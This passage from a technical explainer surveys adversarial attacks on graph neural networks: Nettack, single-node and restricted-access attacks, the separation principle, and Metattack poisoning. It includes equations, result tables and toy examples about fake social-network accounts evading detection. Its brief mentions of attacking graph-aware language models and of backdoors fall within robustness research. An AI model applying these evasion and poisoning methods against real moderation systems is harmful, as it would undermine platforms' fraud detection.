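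*A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) makes the same claim and defines worst-case risk as an average over the worst-case graphs. But the average over the worst graphs can be far higher than the average over all graphs, as in the example, where the two are 100% and 0.009%. The lemma appears again in Abbahaddou's thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2025), so the definition is worth checking when work in this line calls a model "worst-case" robust.

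Expected robustness rules out every harmful edit if $\gamma$ is smaller than the probability of any single altered graph, but this is rarely useful in practice. There are about 7.8 trillion ways to change two pairs of nodes in Cora-ML, so $\gamma$ would have to be below about $1.3 \times 10^{-13}$, and no feasible number of random samples can establish that.

Oddly, the main theorem of Abbahaddou and colleagues gives more than expected robustness. For edits to the features of a GCN with $L$ layers, they prove expected robustness at the level

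$$\gamma = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\; \hat{w}_G \prod_{i=1}^{L} \big\lVert W^{(i)} \big\rVert_{\infty}$$

where the norm of $W^{(i)}$ limits how much layer $i$ can magnify a change, and $\hat{w}_G$ depends on how strongly the graph's links spread it. The proof first shows that no permitted edit changes the output by more than $\gamma\sigma$ and only then converts this limit into a probability. If $\gamma$ is below 1, every permitted change is smaller than $\sigma$, so no edit succeeds at all. If $\gamma$ is 1 or more, the theorem says nothing, since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. In effect, this is a worst-case guarantee.

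The average may still help to compare models. Abbahaddou and colleagues used their bound to design GCORN, a GCN that keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal so that the layers don't magnify changes. GCORN was more accurate than five other models on all five datasets tested, both under random noise and under a gradient-based attack. Under the attack on Cora, the standard GCN's accuracy was 54.1% and GCORN's was 71.1%. Under two levels of random noise, the standard GCN's accuracy was 68.4% and 41.7%, so the stronger noise did more harm than the attack. The noise and the attack had different budgets, however, so this doesn't show that random edits are more dangerous than chosen ones.

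*Probabilistically Robust Learning* proposes a criterion between the average and the worst case. It counts an input as robust if the model is correct on at least a share $1-\rho$ of its perturbations, where $\rho$ is a small tolerance such as 5%. Because the criterion applies to each input separately, it reveals weak spots that an overall average can hide. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every node fails on 1% of its perturbations, or that 1% of nodes fail on all of them. With a tolerance of 5%, every node passes in the first situation, but 1% of nodes do not in the second.

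Using an average also requires choosing a distribution of errors. Uniform sampling makes every altered graph equally likely, but real errors may cluster. If each false link in the averaging example had a 50% chance of going to one of the ten harmful strangers, the label would flip about a quarter of the time. Worst-case correctness requires only a list of the possible errors, not their probabilities. An average is probably the better guide for a laboratory that has measured its errors well, but without such measurements it is hard to interpret.

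### The argument from meaning

1. A representation that captures what a node is does not change when an edit leaves that unchanged.
2. The edits in the perturbation set leave it unchanged.
3. Therefore a model with such a representation gives the node the same label on every graph in the set.

If a model changes the node's label, it has therefore not captured what the node is. Günnemann concludes that understanding adversarial robustness means understanding how well a model generalises. This argument does not assume attackers or errors in the data. It also holds if harmful edits are rare or difficult to make, because a single one is enough to expose the model's failure.

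Carlini and colleagues make a similar case for robustness as a measure of progress. Some image classifiers are more accurate than humans on ordinary images, but small perturbations can reduce them to random guessing, far below what any human would score. This suggests that they make decisions very differently from humans. However, as Gilmer and colleagues note, camouflage and disguises fool people too, and nobody infers that humans don't know what a soldier looks like. A harmful edit shows that the model's grasp of the class is imperfect, not that it has none. Passing the test doesn't show understanding either, since a model that gives every node the same label also passes.

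The idea that a good representation ignores such edits has a deeper problem. A GNN has to infer a node's true class from evidence, and an edit can change the evidence without changing the class. Suppose a genuine user accepts friend requests from 40 fake accounts. She is still genuine, but a careful human moderator might well become suspicious, and relabeling her would be a reasonable inference from misleading evidence. The argument for ignoring edits is more convincing when they are small compared with the remaining evidence. If she has 300 genuine friends and one new fake friend changes her label, the model is giving that link too much weight.

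The most common objection is that the argument rests on the assumption that the edits leave the node's class unchanged. Carlini and colleagues present this as an assumption behind the usual definition of an adversarial example. Uesato and colleagues likewise require a perturbation set small enough that the true label stays the same. With images, a person can check this by looking at the altered picture. Günnemann warns that this isn't practical with graphs, and that it is hard even to define when two graphs are similar.

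How safe the assumption is depends on what the classes mean. A fake account is fake whoever its friends are, so editing its friendships cannot change its true label. But if the task is to predict which community a person belongs to, friendships may partly define membership, in which case enough new ones would change the true label, and a model that kept its original prediction would be wrong.

### Which premises need evidence

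Two of the questions above are not empirical. How much ordinary accuracy an operator should give up to avoid a rare disaster depends on what the operator values. Whether a good representation should ignore edits that leave the node unchanged depends on how one defines a good representation.

The remaining premises are empirical. The security argument depends on whether people with something to gain control part of the graph and can find harmful edits with the access they have, which has to be checked for each system. It also depends on chosen edits doing much more damage than random ones. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with random edits supports this, but only for one simplified model on one citation network.

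The reliability argument depends on how many edges in a real network are false, because that determines which perturbation budget makes sense. It also depends on where the false edges tend to be, which affects whether an average over random errors is a fair forecast of performance.

The argument from meaning assumes that the permitted edits don't change a node's true class. Testing this assumption requires true labels from a source other than the model, such as a moderator who investigates the account or a simulated graph whose labels follow a known rule.

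## Changing the label of one node

The security argument depends on whether attackers can find harmful edits. In 2018 Zügner and colleagues introduced Nettack, an algorithm that edits a graph to change a GCN's prediction for one chosen node. When Nettack could make two more edits than the target had links, the GCN misclassified almost every target. Researchers still test new models against Nettack. *RGDM* (2026), for example, reports that a standard GCN's accuracy on Cora falls from 81.4% to 75.1% with one Nettack edit per target, and to 68.0% with three.

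### How Nettack chooses its edits

Nettack trains one simple surrogate model on the clean graph and looks for edits that make it misclassify the target node. This avoids retraining the real model for every candidate graph. The real model then trains on the edited graph.

**The surrogate.** Removing the ReLU step from the two-layer GCN leaves

$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}^2 X W\big)$$

because the two weight tables then multiply into a single table $W$. Softmax doesn't change which class scores highest, so Nettack works directly with the scores $\hat{A}^2 X W$. The entry $[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}$ is the weight that node $u$'s features have in the prediction for $v$. If $u$ and $v$ share a link but no other neighbours, it is

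$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\left(\frac{1}{d_v} + \frac{1}{d_u}\right)$$

The account in the earlier example has two friends, the first with two friends and the second with 26. After two layers, the first friend has a weight of 0.22 and the second 0.04.

**The loss.** For a target $v$ with true class $c_v$, Nettack tries to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq c_v} [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{vc} - [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{v c_v}$$

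The loss is the classification margin with its sign reversed. If the surrogate gives a fake account a score of 2.0 for "fake" and 0.5 for "genuine", the loss is −1.5. The surrogate misclassifies the account when the loss is above zero.

The score of a candidate edge is the loss after adding it, or after deleting it if it already exists. The product $XW$ doesn't depend on the edges, so Nettack computes it once. For each candidate, only the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ needs updating. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry without multiplying the matrices again. A direct attack on a node in Cora-ML has only 2,809 possible edges to score.

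**Scoring a feature.** Giving node $u$ the feature $i$ changes the loss by

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\,\big(W_{ic} - W_{i c_v}\big)$$

where $c$ is the strongest wrong class. The first factor is how much $u$ counts in the target's prediction, and the second is how strongly the feature favours the wrong class over the true one. Removing a feature changes the loss by the same amount with the opposite sign.

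Nettack compares the best edge edit with the best feature edit and makes whichever gives the higher loss. It then scores the candidates again on the edited graph and repeats this until it has used up the budget. It skips edits that would fail either of two tests for unnoticeable changes. Because this greedy search picks one edit at a time, it can miss two edits that do little harm separately but a lot together, so a failed Nettack attack doesn't prove that a node is robust.

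With two layers, the model in the averaging example averages each account's score with its friends' scores, then averages the results in the same way. The target scores 0.5 and has two friends, who each score 1 and have no other friends. After the first round, the target has 0.83 and each friend has 0.75. The second round gives the target $(0.83 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 \approx 0.78$, which is positive, so the model correctly labels it fake.

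Deleting a friend would lower the target's final average only to 0.75. Suppose the attacker can also link the target to accounts that each score −2 and have one other friend, who also scores −2. One such link lowers the average to 0.11, so the greedy search picks it over the deletion. A second link lowers the average to −0.23, which flips the label.

### Why exact scores beat gradients

Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes when a pixel changes slightly. An attacker can do the same with graphs by pretending that an edge can have any weight between 0 and 1. But a real edge is either present or absent, and the effect of a very weak edge can poorly predict the effect of a full one.

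In the two-layer example, suppose the target could befriend an account that scores 1 and whose only other friend scores 0.6. That account averages 0.8 after the first round, slightly above the target's final average of 0.778. A very weak link would therefore raise the target's average, so an attacker following the gradient to lower it would reject the link. But the gradient has the wrong sign for a full link, which also brings the target's own 0.5 into the new friend's average and lowers that average to 0.7. The target's final average then falls to 0.769.

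Zügner and colleagues found that gradients often disagreed with the actual changes in loss, sometimes in sign. How much this matters depends on the graph. A gradient-based attack was almost as good as Nettack on Cora-ML but much worse on PolBlogs, the network of political blogs.

### The experiment and its results

Zügner and colleagues divided the labels at random five times. For each split, they chose 40 test nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly: the 10 with the largest margins, the 10 with the smallest, and 20 at random. The budget for each target was its number of links plus 2. After each attack, they retrained the model on the edited graph and checked whether it still classified the target correctly.

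The table gives the share of targets that the retrained model classified correctly. "Cora" here means Cora-ML. Column Network (CLN) is another GNN, and DeepWalk learns a representation of each node from the links alone.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, CLN | Cora, DeepWalk | Citeseer, GCN | PolBlogs, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
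| Gradient, direct | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random links to other classes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

On Cora-ML, the GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly on the clean graph and 1% after the direct attack. It still classified 61% correctly when the edits were random links from the target to nodes of other classes. These results support the claim that chosen edits do far more damage than random ones. The earlier evidence for that claim came from a single simplified model.

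The 1% is not the accuracy over the whole graph, because half of the targets had unusually large or small margins and each target got its own edited graph. The edit budget was also large. A target with 27 links, the average on PolBlogs, could receive 29 edits, enough for its false neighbours to outnumber the real ones.

The generous budget also affects how the results vary with degree. The share of targets classified correctly fell from 0.878 to 0.003 among those with one to five links, and from 1.0 to 0.05 among those with more than 100. Well-connected nodes look only slightly harder to flip, but they also received far more edits. With the same number of edits for every target, the difference would probably be much larger.

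Measured robustness depends on the attack as well as the budget. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) reports evasion attacks with up to five edits on OGB-arXiv, a larger citation network. PR-BCD made a GCN misclassify 39.3% of the targets and a GraphSAGE model 28.0%. SGA reversed the order, with 58.7% for the GCN and 71.3% for GraphSAGE. Testing with PR-BCD alone would suggest that GraphSAGE is more robust, but the GCN misclassifies fewer targets under SGA, the stronger attack on both models.

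### What the attacker needs to know

Nettack computes its edits on the surrogate, without access to the model it attacks, and the results for the GCN, Column Network and DeepWalk show that those edits transfer. DeepWalk doesn't use features, so link edits alone were enough to reduce the share of targets it classified correctly on Cora-ML from 82% to 2%. The attacks transferred less well on PolBlogs, where Column Network still classified 47% of the targets correctly after the direct attack. DeepWalk even did better there after the influencer attack than on the clean graph, at 91% against 63%.

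*TrustGLM* (2025) used Nettack to attack models that combine graphs with large language models by editing the graphs' links. It describes the attack as "gray-box" because the attacker needs the training data but not the target model's architecture or weights.

Zügner and colleagues also tested attackers who see only part of the graph. They gave Nettack only the nodes closest to the target and trained the surrogate on those, then copied the edits to the full graph and trained a GCN on it. A direct attack still did substantial damage with only 10% of the graph, or about 280 nodes of Cora-ML, although it needed more edits than with the full graph. This is plausible because a direct attack needs only a few suitable nodes to link to. Influencer attacks required 75% of the graph.

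Keeping the model secret therefore gives a social network limited protection. The owner of a fake account may be able to see the profiles and friendships around it, although he would still need some labels to train a surrogate.

### Why influencer attacks are harder

In the influencer attacks, Nettack could edit five randomly chosen neighbours of the target but not the target itself. On Cora-ML, the model still classified 67% of the targets correctly. These attacks were less effective than linking the target to random nodes of other classes.

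The two-layer averaging example shows why. Two new links at the target flip its label. Now suppose the attacker controls only one of the target's friends and links that friend to accounts that score −2. After the first round, the target still has 0.83 and the other friend 0.75, which add up to 1.58. To make the final average negative, the hijacked friend's own average has to fall below −1.58. With $m$ new links it is

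$$\frac{1 + 0.5 - 2m}{2 + m}$$

which is about −1.577 for 11 links and −1.607 for 12. The attacker therefore needs 12 links instead of two.

Each added link has less effect than the last, because the friend's average can never fall below −2. If the target had a third friend like the other two, the three accounts outside the attacker's control would add up to 2.375, and no number of such links at the hijacked friend could flip the label. This may be why the influencer attack had so little effect on PolBlogs, where a node has 27 links on average and the GCN still classified 86% of the targets correctly.

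### Attacks through a single other node

*Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) tests an even more limited attacker, who can change only the features of one node other than the target. The evasion attacks on a trained two-layer GCN follow the gradient to choose those features. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with a separate attack on each test node. The Twitter graph comes from a dataset on hateful users.

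| Node whose features change | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| Random node within reach | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
| Random node that isn't a neighbour | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| The target itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 80.1 |

A random attacker lowered accuracy on Cora by 9 percentage points, and one who picked the neighbour with the fewest links lowered it by 19. This fits the formula for $[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}$, in which a neighbour with fewer links has a larger weight. Choosing this neighbour requires no knowledge of the model. On Twitter, editing this neighbour did more harm than editing the target itself, though the results varied widely between runs.

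The limits on these changes were fairly loose, although Finkelshtein and colleagues describe the changes as slight. On Cora, an attacker could add or remove any number of words below the average number per paper, though the attack usually needed fewer.

They also tried changing a single edge. Accuracy on Cora fell to 70.5% when the attacker could add or remove one edge of a randomly chosen node, and to 29.7% when the attacker could change any one edge in the graph. The second attack chose the edge by its gradient, so gradients can be used to find very harmful edges, even though they are misleading for others. The attacker could choose an edge at the target, and the low accuracy is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that about 1.3 edits per target were enough on Cora.

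Finkelshtein and colleagues compare their results with 67.0% for Nettack's influencer attack and 61.0% for random links. These figures match those for Cora-ML in the original Nettack experiment, which used specially selected targets and a retrained model, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger.

### Attackers with restricted access

Real attackers often can't choose which accounts to control. A spammer may own a few bots but is unlikely to hijack a celebrity's account. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, by Ma, Ding and Mei, studies attackers who see neither the model's weights nor its predictions. They may change the features of only 1% of the nodes, and may not edit the best-connected ones. They aim to lower accuracy across the graph rather than change the predicted label of one node, but they face a similar problem in choosing which nodes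 to edit.

Ma and colleagues choose nodes using random walks. A walker starts at a node and at each step either stays or moves to a neighbour, all with equal probability. Let $[M^L]_{ji}$ be the probability that a walk from $j$ is at $i$ after $L$ steps. The importance of node $i$ is then

$$I_i = \sum_{j} [M^L]_{ji}$$

In a model that takes plain averages, $[M^L]_{ji}$ is also the weight of node $i$'s features in the prediction for $j$. In the two-layer averaging example, the target's own score has a weight of 4/9 in its final average, and each friend's score has a weight of 5/18. An attacker can calculate these weights from the links alone.

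Editing the nodes with the highest importance greatly increased the model's loss but flipped few additional predictions. Important nodes often influence the same predictions, and a prediction that is already wrong can't be flipped again. Ma and colleagues therefore improved the method so that, after picking a node, it excludes that node's neighbours and stops counting the predictions that the node probably already flips.

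When the attacker could not edit the best-connected 10% of nodes, the improved method lowered a two-layer GCN's accuracy on Citeseer from 75.1% to 65.1%, compared with 71.3% for randomly chosen nodes. On Cora it lowered the GCN's accuracy from 85.6% to 78.5%, and picking the nodes with the most links worked about as well. Accuracy dropped much more in models with seven layers. For one of them, it fell from 86.2% to 52.7% on Cora, perhaps because each edit affects nodes up to seven hops away.

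Ma and colleagues did use the model's gradients, averaged over all nodes, to decide which 2% of the features to change and in which direction. They argue that a real attacker would know this much from experience with the subject, as a spammer may know which words look suspicious.

### The separation principle

The experiments of 2018 to 2020 showed that attackers can find harmful edits, but gave no general formula for the worst one. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) derives a formula for edits to features, under two simplifying assumptions. The model is linear (a GCN without the ReLU steps), and the features are continuous, so an edit can change them by any amount within a total budget.

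Let $\Delta X$ be the table of changes to the features. In a linear GCN with $L$ layers, it changes the scores by $\hat{A}^L \Delta X W$. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\Delta X} \big\lVert \hat{A}^L\, \Delta X\, W \big\rVert_2^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{u,i} (\Delta X_{ui})^2 \le \gamma$$

where the norm measures how far the scores move across the whole graph. Mafi and colleagues prove that an optimal solution is

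$$\Delta X^*_{ui} = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\sqrt{d_u}}{\sqrt{\sum_k d_k}}\; w_i$$

where $d_u$ is the number of links of node $u$, counting the link to itself, and $w$ is the direction in feature space that $W$ magnifies the most. The graph alone determines how large the edit is at each node, and the weights alone determine which features change. This is the separation principle. A node with $d = 100$ receives an edit five times as large as a node with $d = 4$.

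The square root comes from the weights in $\hat{A}$. If every node $u$ has the value $\sqrt{d_u}$, one round of the GCN's weighted averaging gives node $v$

$$\sum_{u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}} \sqrt{d_u} = \frac{d_v}{\sqrt{d_v}} = \sqrt{d_v}$$

where the sum runs over $v$ and its neighbours. The pattern therefore passes through every layer unchanged. In a connected graph, all patterns at right angles to it shrink, so an attacker who spreads the budget over them wastes some of it. The same allocation is optimal however many layers the model has.

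### How far the result applies to real models

The optimum of this simplified problem is not, in general, an upper bound on the damage to a real GCN with ReLU, although Mafi and colleagues say it is. A single node with one feature, $x$, gives a counterexample. The first layer turns $x$ into the hidden values $x$ and $-x$, and the second adds them up. Without ReLU the output is always zero, so no edit can change it, but with ReLU, changing $x$ from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. The theorem still holds for the linear model.

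The attack also maximises how far the scores move, not the number of wrong labels. On Cora-ML with a budget of $\gamma = 100$, it lowered a real GCN's accuracy by 57.4 percentage points, while a standard gradient attack with 40 steps lowered it by 76.2. On Pubmed, the gradient attack lowered accuracy by 64.1 points and this attack by 43.7. The formula therefore finds a harmful edit quickly, but not the worst one for these models.

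The separation itself had better experimental support. Mafi and colleagues replaced each part of the solution with a random one and attacked the same GCN on Cora-ML, where its clean accuracy was 85.5%. Accuracy stayed at 85.4% when the features were chosen at random. It fell to 74.3% with the theorem's features but random edit sizes across the nodes, and to 28.1% when both parts followed the theorem.

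The paper also tested its attack on three small graphs of web pages in which most links join different classes, and the attack did more damage on average than the gradient attacks. But the paper reports that the largest eigenvalue of $\hat{A}$ on these graphs is about 2.2 to 2.3, although its proof shows that this eigenvalue is always 1. The measured matrix can't be the one in the theorem, so it is unclear what we can conclude about the theorem from these results.

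In an attack on a single target $t$, the size of the edit at node $u$ is instead proportional to $[\hat{A}^L]_{tu}$, the weight of $u$ in the target's prediction. The attack changes the features that most favour the strongest wrong class over the true one. Mafi and colleagues adapt this to binary features in SepAttack, which flips the features with the highest product of these two factors.

This is the same product that Nettack uses to score features, so with the same weights and the same wrong class, the two methods would rank the features identically. But in tests on Cora with five feature changes at the target, SepAttack flipped 23.0% of the targets and Nettack flipped 19.5%. SepAttack took about 5 milliseconds per target, compared with about 350 for Nettack. SepAttack's success rate is probably higher because it uses the weights of the model under attack and tries both signs of the edit,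 while Nettack relies on a surrogate and skips edits that would be easy to notice.

These success rates are far below Nettack's near-total success in 2018, but that experiment allowed edits to links and usually a larger budget. Zügner and colleagues found that changing links affected the surrogate model more than changing features did. The separation principle doesn't cover changes to links, a case Mafi and colleagues leave open.

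### Why the largest edits go to the nodes that are hardest to flip

According to the theorem, the largest edits are at nodes with many links, because these nodes influence many predictions. They are also the hardest targets, since their own predictions depend on many neighbours.

In the one-layer averaging model, if an account has 30 friends who have no other friends, lowering its score by 1 lowers each friend's average by 1/2, because each friend averages only two scores. The total change across the friends is 15. The account's own average falls by only 1/31, because it averages 31 scores. An attacker who wants to move as many scores as possible should therefore edit this account, but an attacker who wants to flip this account's label needs many edits.

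When an attacker has only one target, an account's usefulness depends on its weight in the target's prediction, not its influence on the rest of the graph. Among the target's friends, the one with the fewest links usually has the most weight.

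## Corrupting the graph before training

Nettack chooses its edits using a surrogate model with fixed weights, although the real model trains on the edited graph and learns different weights. This simplification works for a single target node because a few bad neighbours are enough to change its predicted class. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across the whole graph can do more damage by choosing edits that make the model learn the wrong weights.

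### Why poisoning comes naturally and is hard to compute

When a company labels its existing accounts, any false friendships among them are already in the training data. If the company retrains its model every month, an edit that begins as evasion becomes poisoning at the next training run. *GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes poisoning as more realistic than evasion but also more difficult, because the model is retrained after the attack.

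The averaging model shows what retraining changes. Suppose the one-layer version learns its cutoff between fake and genuine accounts during training, instead of having it fixed at zero, and that the learned cutoff is halfway between the averages of two labelled accounts. If the fake account has an average of 1 and the genuine one has an average of −1, the cutoff is 0, and an unlabelled fake account elsewhere in the graph with an average of 0.3 gets the right label.

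The labelled genuine account scores −1 and has two friends who also score −1. If it befriends an account that scores 2, its average rises to $(-3 + 2)/4 = -0.25$, and the cutoff rises to $(1 - 0.25)/2 = 0.375$. The model now labels the distant fake account genuine, although nobody edited anything near it. In an evasion attack, the same link would not change the distant account's label, because the cutoff would stay at 0. The two-hop limit on a GCN's receptive field therefore does not protect against poisoning.

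An attacker can't find the best edits by brute force, because testing each candidate graph requires training a new model. Changing 5% of the edges in Cora-ML means 399 edits, and the number of ways to choose them has more than 1,700 digits.

### Differentiating through training

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, introduced Metattack, which they describe as the first poisoning attack on a node classifier's overall accuracy. It uses a technique for tuning hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. If every training step is differentiable, one can calculate how a small change to a hyperparameter would affect the final loss. Metattack treats the adjacency matrix $A$ as a hyperparameter and changes it to make the trained model worse.

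Training by gradient descent repeats the step

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Since $A$ appears in every step, the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on it. The derivative of the attacker's objective therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

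The meta-gradient is the sum of two parts. The first is the effect of an edge when the weights stay the same, which is all that matters in an evasion attack. The second is the edge's effect on the weights, which Metattack calculates by differentiating each training step in turn, back to the initial weights.

The attacker wants a high loss on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their true labels. Metattack estimates them by self-training. It trains a surrogate on the clean graph and treats the surrogate's predictions as the true labels. Only the attacker's objective uses these predictions, and training still uses only the known labels. The surrogate is the same simplified GCN that Nettack uses, except that it keeps the softmax.

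The attack then repeats four steps until it has used up the budget:

1. Give the surrogate new random weights and train it on the current graph for 100 steps.
2. Compute the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes, using the loss on the unlabelled nodes as $L_{\text{atk}}$.
3. Score each pair as $S(u,v) = (1 - 2A_{uv})\, \nabla^{\text{meta}}_{uv}$. The factor is 1 for an unlinked pair and −1 for a linked pair, because the only possible change to an existing edge is to delete it.
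4. Flip the pair with the highest score, skipping any edit that would isolate a node or noticeably change how many links nodes tend to have.

Gradients can mislead here just as they do in an attack on one node. But an exact score would require a separate training run for every pair, and Metattack needs only one run per edit. (Meta-PGD, a later attack on the same principle, optimises all the edits together.)

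### What changing 5% of the edges does

Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes in each graph and hid the remaining labels from the attacker and the model. They repeated each attack on five random splits and trained every model ten times per attack. The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that the GCN misclassified with 5% of the edges changed.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
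|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| First part of the meta-gradient only | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| DICE (random edits that use the true labels) | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Metattack, loss on the labelled nodes | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Metattack, self-training | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Metattack, true labels known | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

The second row shows that the attack depends on differentiating through training. Without that part of the calculation, the edits did almost no damage on Cora-ML and none on Citeseer. The attack worked about as well with guessed labels as with true ones. On Cora-ML and Citeseer, the version that guessed labels by self-training did slightly more damage than the version given every true label.

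On Cora-ML, the increase in error from 16.6% to 24.5% means about 200 more mistakes among some 2,500 unlabelled nodes, or one for every two edits. Zügner and Günnemann write that their attacks can make a model "near-useless" in production, which is too strong for a GCN that still labels three quarters of the nodes correctly. However, the damage depends heavily on how many edges the attack changes. The error on Cora-ML was 17.0% with 1% of the edges changed, hardly different from the clean graph, but 34.5% with 10% changed.

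On Citeseer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a graph-blind baseline, a logistic regression on the nodes' features.

The edits also transferred to other models, though unevenly. DeepWalk's error rose from 5.3% to 59.0% on PolBlogs, worse than random guessing between the two classes, but didn't rise on Citeseer.

### The weight-swap experiment

Metattack could lower accuracy either by giving the model bad neighbours to average over at prediction time or by corrupting the weights it learns. To separate these effects on Cora-ML, Zügner and Günnemann used a larger attack that changed 25% of the edges. They trained one set of weights on the clean graph and another on the poisoned graph, then ran each set on both graphs. The table shows the accuracies.

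| | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions on the clean graph | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Predictions on the poisoned graph | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Changing about 2,000 edges lowered accuracy by only two percentage points when the model had clean weights, but a model with poisoned weights had low accuracy even on the clean graph. Most of the damage is therefore in the weights, just as deleting the false link after training in the moving cutoff example would leave the cutoff at 0.375. If the company discovers the attack and deletes every false friendship, it recovers only 12 of the 45 points it lost until it also retrains the model.

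Metattack chose these edges for their effect on training. An attacker targeting a model with fixed weights would choose different ones, so the 0.83 isn't evidence that a GCN can withstand an evasion attack of this size.

### Which edges Metattack changes

About 80% of Metattack's edits on Cora-ML were insertions, and most of them joined nodes of different classes:

| Share of all edits (%) | Same class | Different classes |
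|---|---|---|
| Inserted edges | 9.4 | 71.4 |
| Deleted edges | 15.3 | 3.9 |

This pattern is expected under homophily, since links between classes blur the features that tell the classes apart. But it doesn't explain why Metattack works so well. DICE makes only these two kinds of edit, inserting edges between classes and deleting edges within them, and it uses every node's true label. It still raised the error on Cora-ML by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.9 for Metattack, so the choice of which node pairs to edit must matter too.

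Zügner and Günnemann compared the inserted edges with the original ones on three properties: how far apart the two nodes were without the edge, how many shortest paths run through the edge, and how many edges each of the two nodes has. None of these clearly separated the two groups, though Metattack was slightly more likely to connect nodes that had few edges and were far apart. Why the inserted edges are so harmful remained an open question, and a defender who knew the answer could use it to find them.

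### Practical limits

Metattack computes a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card, while Snapchat's graphs have thousands of times as many. To attack Pubmed, which has about 20,000 nodes, they used an approximation that doesn't store the whole training run, and the GCN's error rose from 13.8% to 16.4%.

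The attack also depends on how much of the graph the attacker can see. When Zügner and Günnemann let the attacker see only 30% of the nodes in Cora-ML and change 10% of the edges, the GCN's error reached 21.2%, compared with 34.5% when the attacker saw the whole graph.

Metattack can link any two nodes, but the owner of a fake account can't normally make two strangers become friends. Fang and colleagues therefore poison the graph by adding nodes. To look ordinary, each new node has as many links as a randomly chosen real node and features that are common in one class. A genetic algorithm then chooses the new node's neighbours by repeatedly recombining and mutating the best candidates found so far.

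### How the 2019 figures hold up

Metattack is still in use. Mafi and colleagues cite it as the attack that introduced meta-gradients for poisoning, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) uses it against language models that take a graph as part of their input.

Newer tests of Metattack on ordinary GCNs found smaller increases in error. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) let the attack change 20% of the edges in Cora. The error of a GCN with word-count features rose from 19.0% to 25.4%. In 2019 the attack caused a larger increase on Cora-ML with a budget of only 5% of the edges. Ma, Wang and Yan also tested a 5% budget, but they left the detailed results out of their tables, partly because the attacks had "limited effectiveness" at that level.

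The two experiments used different versions of Cora, and the newer one used a GCN with settings tuned for good performance, so it is unclear which change mattered. On Pubmed, the 20% attack raised the error from 13.8% to 25.9%. The 2019 figures are best read as results for particular models and graphs, not as a general rule that changing 5% of edges adds eight points of error.

The damage from an attack also depends on the nodes' features. Ma, Wang and Yan replaced the word counts with features that language models computed from each node's text. With features from E5-Large, a language model with 300 million parameters, the attack lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 84.4% to 80.6%. The attacked model was therefore nearly as accurate as the word-count model was on the clean graph.

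Models that give more weight to a node's own features also lost less accuracy. Ma, Wang and Yan found GraphSAGE the most robust of three GNNs to attacks on links, and suggest the reason is that it keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbours'. With features from TAPE, which has a language model explain each text before encoding it, GraphSAGE's accuracy on Pubmed fell only from 94.5% to 94.1%.

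Some of these language models had probably been trained on Cora and Pubmed, which might have inflated the results. But the advantage persisted on a citation network of papers from 2023 onwards. There the GCN with E5-Large features fell from 73.1% to 70.0%, and the one with simple word features fell from 57.7% to 51.0%.

An attacker can edit the texts too. On Pubmed, editing only the links lowered the accuracy of the GCN with E5-Large features to 84.7%, and also rewriting the training texts lowered it to 77.1%.

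### Corrupting the known labels

A poisoning attacker can also leave the graph alone and change the labels that the model learns from. This may be easy on a social network. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* that many labels for malicious users come from other users' reports, which an attacker can file himself.

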